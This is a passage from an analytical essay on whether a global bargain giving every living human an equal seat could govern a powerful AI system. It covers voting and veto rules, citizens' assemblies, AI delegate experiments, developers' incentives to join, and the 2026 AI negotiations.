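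Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five datasets, including people's rankings of AI answers to ethical questions, a survey on who should get donated kidneys, and nine political surveys. In 50 of the 319 cases about AI answers and 37 of the 60 about kidneys, simple majority approval accepted at least one option that a minority should have been able to block. Moulin's approach without the adjustment had the opposite fault. In all nine political surveys, it accepted a candidate whom fewer than half of the respondents approved of, and in the typical survey 4 per cent approved of the least popular candidate it accepted. The adjusted rule avoided both faults in every case, as they had already proved it would, so the useful finding is how often the simpler rules fail on real opinions.

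The theory also explains the trouble that Gregg and Jeff caused. Moulin showed that a group can safely have the power to block a share of the options equal to its share of the population. If groups can block more than that, sometimes every option is blocked. davidad's Pareto test lets a single person block all the options, which is 8.3 billion times that person's safe share.

Unfortunately, the safe amount is very small for a village. In a worldwide bargain, more than 8.3 million people would have to agree to block one of 1,000 policies. A lone fanatic couldn't block a policy under this rule, but neither could the shepherd. The rule could protect large minorities, such as a religion or a mid-sized country, while limits on grave harm protected small ones. Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully and leave lying for later work. Computation is less of a worry, at least for a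 finite list of options, because the time needed to measure how close one option comes to being blocked is roughly proportional to the number of people times the number of options. For a continuous range of policies, nobody yet knows how to compute the full set that can't be blocked.

### Citizens' assemblies

According to the AI & Democracy Foundation's *Adoption* page, Aviv Ovadya's team uses ARIA funding to design and coordinate deliberations that define formal safety specifications for advanced AI. Its ARIA work also covers democratic accountability inside AI organisations. The foundation's staff have designed or led more than 30 intensive deliberations for governments and public utilities, according to its *About* page. However, the foundation describes no finished specification, so it is not yet clear whether an assembly's conclusions can be translated into something a verifier can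 check.

Assemblies suit the job in one respect. A specification needs a few numbers that apply to everyone, such as an acceptable chance of flooding the lower town, and people can choose them sensibly only after learning the drawbacks of the alternatives. *what an ai citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility but shouldn't diagnose technical incidents, because they meet over long periods, usually lack the specialist knowledge, and might need information that is dangerous to share. By that division, the valley's residents could decide how much flood risk to tolerate, and engineers would find out why a gate jammed.

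Recent evidence on assemblies about AI is limited, despite the enthusiasm for them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (2025) draws on cases from Paris, Canada, Taiwan, Singapore and the United States, but these show how deliberation has informed public policy, which is a different task from writing a formal specification. AI companies have also run trials, and *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024), which Ovadya co-wrote, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among them. One of the larger trials brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. The organisers recorded participants' opinions before and after the discussions to see how deliberation changed them, according to the *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* from Stanford's Deliberative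 Democracy Lab.

A group of 1,545 people is large for a deliberation, which has usually involved tens or hundreds. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI could lift this limit by summarising many small discussions. Even if the 1,545 were drawn at random from the whole world, about a fifth of such samples would include no one from a group that makes up one-thousandth of humanity, or some 8.3 million people.

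A subtler problem with treating an assembly as a sample is that its members start out typical of the public but, if the process works, stop being typical. After four weekends with hydrologists, they may accept a dam that their neighbours still oppose. Their opinion is then a decent guide to what the public "would endorse on reflection", Ammann's standard, but a poor guide to whether the neighbours are better off in their own view. An assembly could reasonably write the limits in the safety specification, where informed judgement matters more than matching existing opinion, but it shouldn't supply other people's scores.

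### AI delegates

An *AI delegate*, a model that speaks for one person, would in theory give everyone a seat without taking up their time. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website built to try this. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It then checks for open debates at regular intervals and joins those it judges it knows enough about, writing an opinion in the user's name. Agents can also propose statements for the group to adopt. Each agent ranks all the proposals, and a voting rule that compares them in pairs picks the winner. Users can edit anything their agent has written, at any time.

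When Low and colleagues wrote up the results, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 debates. The opinions were suspiciously similar. On a measure of textual similarity where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745 with others in the same debate. The average fell to 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic, but only 33 opinions were written this way. In the worst debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider mix of models, wrote opinions that were no less similar (0.747). Agents with longer notes wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more similar.

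Similar wording doesn't prove that an agent has misrepresented anyone, since people who sign up for such a site may agree on a lot. But the gap between the two kinds of opinion suggests that the model's defaults fill in whatever the user hasn't said, which is consistent with what Peng and colleagues found when they tested digital twins.

In a bargain among billions, errors that delegates share are worse than random ones. Independent errors average out, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.01, 8.3 billion delegates estimate the average wish no better than 100 independent ones would. Whoever trains the model would also in effect control a bloc the size of humanity, and could exaggerate on its behalf as the 10 per cent did in the example with A, B and C.

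Low and colleagues rely on users to correct their own agents, but few do. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, only 8 ever revised one, even though a weekly email points each user to the contribution most likely to be wrong. A correction generally updates the agent's notes for future debates but leaves similar mistakes in past ones, so the more an agent contributes, the more its user has to correct.

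They also compared ten ways of turning the opinions in ten debates into one statement. The site's own method produced statements that represented the agents' opinions well but were vague, and two AI judges scored them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practical usefulness. Asking a single model to read all the opinions and be specific raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9. It is unclear whether these more specific statements still represented the group, because one judge preferred them to a plain summary 26 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent.

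A stricter test, which Low and colleagues take from earlier work by Daniel Jarrett and others, is whether delegates bring a group to the same decision its members would have reached themselves. This test makes sense for a committee of five, but it is far too easy to pass among 8.3 billion people, since a delegate could get everything about the shepherd wrong without changing the outcome. A bargain that promises something to each person therefore requires checking each delegate individually.

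Some researchers would rather keep people in the discussion. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI should make it easier to take part without replacing human choices with a machine's judgement. However, *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) warns that tools built on deep learning conflict with the democratic demand that others be able to repeat the steps that led to a decision. Anyone with the 33 terabytes of scores could rerun the Nash calculation and get the same answer, but they couldn't check in the same way how a model had turned a villager's interview into a score of 6.

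Delegates might do more good by warning people than by negotiating for them. Once the organisers had published a proposed policy, each person's delegate could compare it with what she had said and warn her if it threatened something she cared about. She would then decide whether to object. If 1 per cent of people got a false alarm, 83 million of them would waste a few minutes, but that would be worth it to find people the policy would harm, whom a random sample would almost certainly miss. The shepherd has no phone, so the organisers would still have to send somebody up to the spring.

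## Getting governments and developers to accept equal seats

A bargain with a seat for everyone would give a shepherd the same weight as the president of the United States, but the president could refuse to take part and the shepherd could not stop him. Governments and companies control the chips, the data centres and the most capable models, so the bargain can go ahead only if enough of them accept a rule that gives them no extra weight for their power.

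Critics who call this naive often combine three complaints: nobody could compute the bargain, the powerful would never accept it, and working on it takes effort away from achievable safeguards. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, the bargain is hard to compute mostly because reliable scores are hard to get, but even perfect scores wouldn't make a government accept the result.

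### What developers would have to give up

Kolly and Segerie object that davidad's plan puts a "political bargain in place of outer alignment". Outer alignment means giving an AI a goal that matches what people really want. They say that davidad leaves that problem to negotiators, and that the outcome then directs an AI powerful enough to change the world. They hope most parties would put humanity's survival first and adversarial testing would catch harmful demands, but they aren't sure how far to rely on either.

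Equal seats for every living human would settle two of the four open questions about stakeholders, namely who takes part and with what weight. That is an attraction of the literal reading, although powerful parties will probably like those answers least. The other two questions, how to represent people and how to measure their gains and losses, would remain as hard as before.

Their other worry is the *alignment tax*, the extra time and resources needed to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one. Kolly and Segerie think the major laboratories would have to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and longer if the simulation needs a lot of computing. Because the plan relies on AI systems close to human level to help build the world model, the pause would come late in the race, when a single laboratory that refused to stop could overtake the others.

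davidad expects the world model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One reviewer of the post finds it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be that easy, and doubts that developers would pay the tax even if every technical part worked. The reviewer also doubts that the approach could prove a robot factory safe. If that's right, developers would be giving up profitable products as well as a year's progress.

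One of the post's two authors reviewed it in the winter of 2024–25 and called international coordination an even bigger bottleneck than expected. Governments were not seriously considering a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory modelled on the European physics centre. The author rightly added that this counts against other plans too, but a plan that also asks governments to give up their usual influence faces a further obstacle.

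### Why a rival might join anyway

In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, davidad replies that decision-makers will join a coalition more readily if they can see how it will govern the result, and if that plan looks better for everyone than the status quo. Without such a plan, a government that stops racing has to trust its rivals to be generous later. He adds that the argument works only if decision-makers believe the race could end in catastrophe even for the winner. In 2023 he was more optimistic than some that this belief was already widespread.

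Suppose, for illustration, that each developer values sole control of a powerful AI at 100, a place in a fair bargain at 40, losing the race at 10 and a catastrophe at 0. Suppose also that joining the bargain removes the danger of catastrophe.

| Developer | Chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Value of racing at a 20% risk of catastrophe | When it would rather join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60% | 51.2 | If the risk is above 37.5% |
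| Straggler | 10% | 15.2 | At any risk |

At a moderate risk, the straggler joins but the leader stays out, and the race continues. If the leader valued its place in the bargain at 60 instead of 40, it would join at any risk above about 6 per cent.

How much a leader would lose by accepting an equal seat depends on what it wants. A leader that mainly wants better medicine and a comfortable life loses little by sharing a much richer world with everyone else, but one that wants to stay ahead of rivals would lose most of what it was racing for. The loss is less clear for some developers who race mainly because they fear living under a competitor's AI, since a bargain whose terms they could verify would protect them from that.

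davidad has other selling points. Backers could present the plan as a matter of fairness and public benefit, which may appeal to governments that are tired of hearing about safety. Its components also suit the strengths of different laboratories, so he thinks many companies and countries could each contribute a part, as they did with the International Space Station. And early versions could help the parties decide how to divide research money and computing power. That would be a cheap trial of the whole idea, since laboratories that won't let a solver divide a research budget are unlikely to let one choose a policy for the world.

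However, these arguments require only a result that everyone prefers to racing, not equal seats, and davidad's own caveat about "high-bargaining-power stakeholders" allows for unequal ones.

### Walking away from a fair offer

The random dictator fallback does not account for a rich country's ability to walk away from the bargain. Suppose the leader in the table values the lottery at 5, a world with no superintelligence at 15, and the bargain at 40. In the solver, the bargain is a large gain over either fallback. The leader still refuses because it can try to build the superintelligence itself, and it values that attempt at 51.

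The organisers could instead set each party's fallback at what it expects to get from the race. The leader would then have no reason to refuse, but more powerful parties would get larger shares, and the herder in Niger would start bargaining from whatever the winner chose to leave her.

They could also keep the fair fallback and offer the leading governments and developers a larger share of the gains in return for their consent. If the gains can be divided, and the leaders would settle for a tenth of them on top of their ordinary seats, everyone else would get nine-tenths of an equal share. Most people would be wise to accept that. But once strength earns a bonus, every government has a reason to build up its forces before the talks begin.

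### One living human, one vote

A sharp dispute about equal weights took place in 2025 in the comments on *Moral Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong arguing that AI should benefit all sentient beings, not only humans. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, defended counting only humans, with equal weight for each. The dispute concerned Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, but bargaining over guaranteed-safe AI raises the same political question.

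Habryka first argued that people get a say because others need their cooperation to build the AI, whereas nobody needs the cooperation of animals. Anyone who cares about animals, he added, can use their own influence to protect them. His opponent replied that a bargain based on this kind of power would heavily over-represent heads of state and the employees of AI companies.

That reply seems right, because nobody needs the herder's cooperation either. If being unable to obstruct the project were a reason to leave out animals, it would also be a reason to leave out most of humanity.

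Habryka's better argument is that equal weight is a *focal point*, an option that people settle on because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Habryka thinks "each alive human one vote" stands out in the same way. He considers any reasonable allocation so much better than a fight over world domination that he wouldn't quibble about the details. More complicated schemes give people more to fight over, and each exception, whether for animals, ancestors or God, encourages another group to seek its own.

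His opponent thought equal weighting so implausible that it was hardly worth discussing as a practical solution. If humans kept control of AI at all, the opponent expected a few powerful people, some of them representing nations, to negotiate an ad hoc division. The opponent knew of no bargain that had given everyone in the world equal weight, and pointed out that most democracies don't weight their own citizens equally. In the US Senate, for example, Wyoming has as many seats as California, which has more than sixty times as many people.

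Habryka answered that a grossly unequal deal is also implausible, because the people it left out would panic and start racing. The parties would also have to audit the AI's instructions, and simple principles are easier to check. He expected any AI systems that helped with the negotiations to favour a simple and inclusive rule.

Other commenters doubted that democratic habits would carry over to AI. One pointed out that no country holds a referendum on its nuclear strike policy. Habryka thought this a poor comparison, because a nuclear decision may have to be made in minutes, while an AI's values can be chosen more slowly. Another commenter argued that governments share power with citizens largely because they need their labor, and may stop sharing it when machines can do the work. If so, ordinary people have more leverage now than they will later, which is a reason to settle the terms early.

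Focal points work best when people care much more about agreeing than about what they agree on. Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested this in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). Their participants often coordinated on an obvious choice when both would earn the same from it, but much less often when one would earn even slightly more than the other. The stakes in the AI bargain are far more unequal. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and China about 17 per cent, so with equal seats Americans together would have about a quarter of the weight of the Chinese. American negotiators might find "half each" or "one country, one vote" just as natural as equal seats.

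Equal weight therefore seems unlikely to be adopted, but it can still serve as a standard for judging the deals that powerful parties make. Since 1964, American courts have judged state legislative maps by whether districts have roughly equal populations. Hardly any map makes them exactly equal, but everyone can see how far each map falls short.

Rather than interviewing everyone, researchers could use a random sample of 10,000 people to estimate which policy an equal-seats bargain would choose, then publish the difference between that policy and the one the governments chose. No court could make the governments change course, but a delegation from a poor country could cite the published figure when arguing for a change. The sample would still leave out most people, so a small difference wouldn't prove that nobody had lost out.

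### The debate on deep democracy

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) makes the moral case for something close to equal seats. He would align advanced AI to a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function". Elections fall well short of this because a ballot usually records which option a voter prefers, not how much they care. John points to bargaining theory and to quadratic voting, in which people can buy extra votes on an issue, each at a higher price than the last.

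He presents deep democracy as a second-best option. Most people would like an AI that shares their own values, but they have no say over what developers build, and imposing their values on everyone else would be coercive. If many groups tried, they would race each other and destroy much of what they wanted. Under deep democracy, a 51 per cent majority couldn't take everything, and people with very unusual values would still get some part of the future. It would also reduce the damage if the most popular moral theory turned out to be wrong.

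One critic asked who would choose to give everyone an equal seat. An individual gets more of what she wants from an AI that pursues her own aims. A company adapts its models to many uses and sells them to customers who give their own instructions, so its executives may never choose a set of values. A leader who controlled the world through a single AI could give up that control instead of keeping it and running a fair procedure.

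This objection is strong against a bargain over AI in general, because thousands of separate systems don't share one policy to bargain about. It is weaker against problem 13, which concerns a single course of action that would affect everybody.

The critic also argued that trade already lets people with different wants help each other without a central authority. People with little money have little influence in trade, and the critic suggested redistributing wealth as a possible remedy. Redistribution might do more for the shepherd than a seat would. But if a policy dries up his spring, he can't buy the water back, so he would still need a safety limit.

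Another commenter had tried Nash bargaining between moral outlooks that shared a budget. When the fallback gave each outlook its own share of the money, the outlooks generally ranked the fallback above any compromise. With a neutral fallback of zero, they reached compromises, but many still ranked having their own share higher. Governments may well behave the same way, because a country that can already get most of what it wants at home gains little from a worldwide bargain.

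A defender of deep democracy conceded that the bargainers might have to sacrifice somebody, or give up one of their requirements, to make the problem manageable. Taking part would then no longer be in everyone's interest. That may be acceptable in a philosophical ideal, but davidad's case for joining the coalition depends on everyone being better off.

### The vote before deployment

Under the weighted majority vote that davidad suggests for the final review, the stakeholders can still reject the policy that the solver has chosen.

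Majority rule is hard to reconcile with a bargain that is supposed to leave nobody worse off. If every score were accurate and people voted only on their own gains, nobody would have a reason to vote no. A no vote therefore suggests a problem, which may be that the elicitor misrecorded the voter's wishes, that the voter distrusts the world model, or that she is holding out for a better offer. If all 8.3 billion people voted and 51 per cent said yes, majority rule would deploy a policy that about 4 billion people had rejected, even though the solver had scored it as an improvement for them.

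Requiring unanimity would bring back the veto that let Gregg and Jeff block everything. The organisers would do better to treat the vote partly as a test of the scores. If nearly everyone in the fishing village votes no, they should find out why before anyone opens a sluice, no matter how large the majority in favour is elsewhere.

The parties should also vote on any lottery before the draw takes place. davidad allows the solver to use a random draw, but as he describes the process, the draw seems to come before the vote. Suppose the solver proposes a coin toss between the city's favourite timetable and the farms' favourite, and the city has 60 per cent of the votes. If the farms win the toss, the city can vote no and ask for another. One repeat raises the city's chance of getting its timetable from 50 to 75 per cent, and with unlimited repeats it can wait until it wins.

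A majority could also keep rejecting fair policies until the minority accepted worse terms. Waiting might hurt the city, but it would hurt the villagers without clean water more. If the majority can change the voting rule, it can also weaken the minority's protection in every later round. Several twentieth-century democracies elected leaders who then dismantled democracy. Germany recovered, but people might not be able to take back control of a superintelligence. A time limit on the policy therefore helps only if the majority can't extend it.

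Despite these faults, governments may like the vote more than any other part of the plan. They already belong to institutions that weight votes by power. The International Monetary Fund gives the United States about 16.5 per cent of the votes and requires 85 per cent for its most important decisions, so the United States can block any of them. A review with similar weights would reassure powerful governments, but the equal seats would then apply only to the calculation, not to the decision that follows it.

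### The 2023 timetable and the talks of 2026

davidad's 2023 roadmap, in the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, put the early research and the first industry projects in that same year. Under his fastest schedule the laboratories would formally agree to invest more in the plan by late 2024 or 2025, and in any case by 2028. Before asking them, he wanted a public position paper with famous names on it and introductions to the chief executives. An international consortium would follow. He wanted it credibly in place by 2029, so that people who favour rapid progress wouldn't see the plan as a slowdown.

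The author who reviewed the post in the winter of 2024–25 thought the laboratories' agreement was "almost here", because davidad had ARIA's funding and had published a position paper with AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. That was optimistic, since neither is a commitment from a laboratory, and ARIA has since turned towards mathematical tools and cybersecurity. The outer deadlines of 2028 and 2029 haven't passed, but the bargaining mechanism was meant to be ready before the laboratories signed, and nobody has yet specified one for billions of people.

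Few parties negotiated over AI in 2026. In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The same month, the United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's people, agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

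These negotiators fit the prediction made by Habryka's opponent, but they are only weak evidence for it, because neither set of talks was about how to divide the benefits of AI or whose wishes a powerful system should follow. Voluntary promises about audits burden the companies much less than the year-long halt that Kolly and Segerie thought necessary. The accord does show that fierce competitors will sign a common document, which davidad's plan also needs, but they signed this one without giving anyone else a seat.

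### Whether equal seats get in the way of smaller steps

The complaint that bargaining is a distraction applies whether or not the bargain would work. A commenter on davidad's post who had also thought about bargaining systems considered them less important than solving the core of alignment first. That order is reasonable, because even perfectly fair instructions are useless if the AI ignores them.

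The shortage of working examples is harder to excuse. In a review, the same author called the complete lack of prototypes the main reason for not recommending such "safe by design" plans to policymakers. Nearly two years had passed since the post suggested a small video-game-style demonstration. If the idea was simple, somebody should have built one by then, and if it wasn't, policymakers should know. A prototype of the bargain could be just as small. Its developers could ask the residents of one valley to set a reservoir timetable, then check after a dry summer whether any of them had lost out.

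Such questions have cost little so far, since ARIA gave them only a small share of its programme's budget. Negotiators' time is scarcer than money. If diplomats refused to discuss anything else until every human had an equal seat, they could delay measures that would protect people sooner, such as a hotline for AI accidents or a shared limit on dangerous experiments.

Public involvement can also grow in steps. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that democratic processes are especially valuable for AI decisions that affect society as a whole. As promising first steps, they cite Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which used public input to write principles for a model. A company can run such an exercise on its own, without waiting for a treaty or for its rivals.

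Such exercises don't give anyone a veto, and the company can ignore the result. But they give organisers practice in asking people what they want, and they let outsiders see whether a developer keeps its word when the answer is inconvenient. If a developer won't follow 1,000 people's advice about a chatbot, it probably won't accept a bargain that includes all 8.3 billion people.
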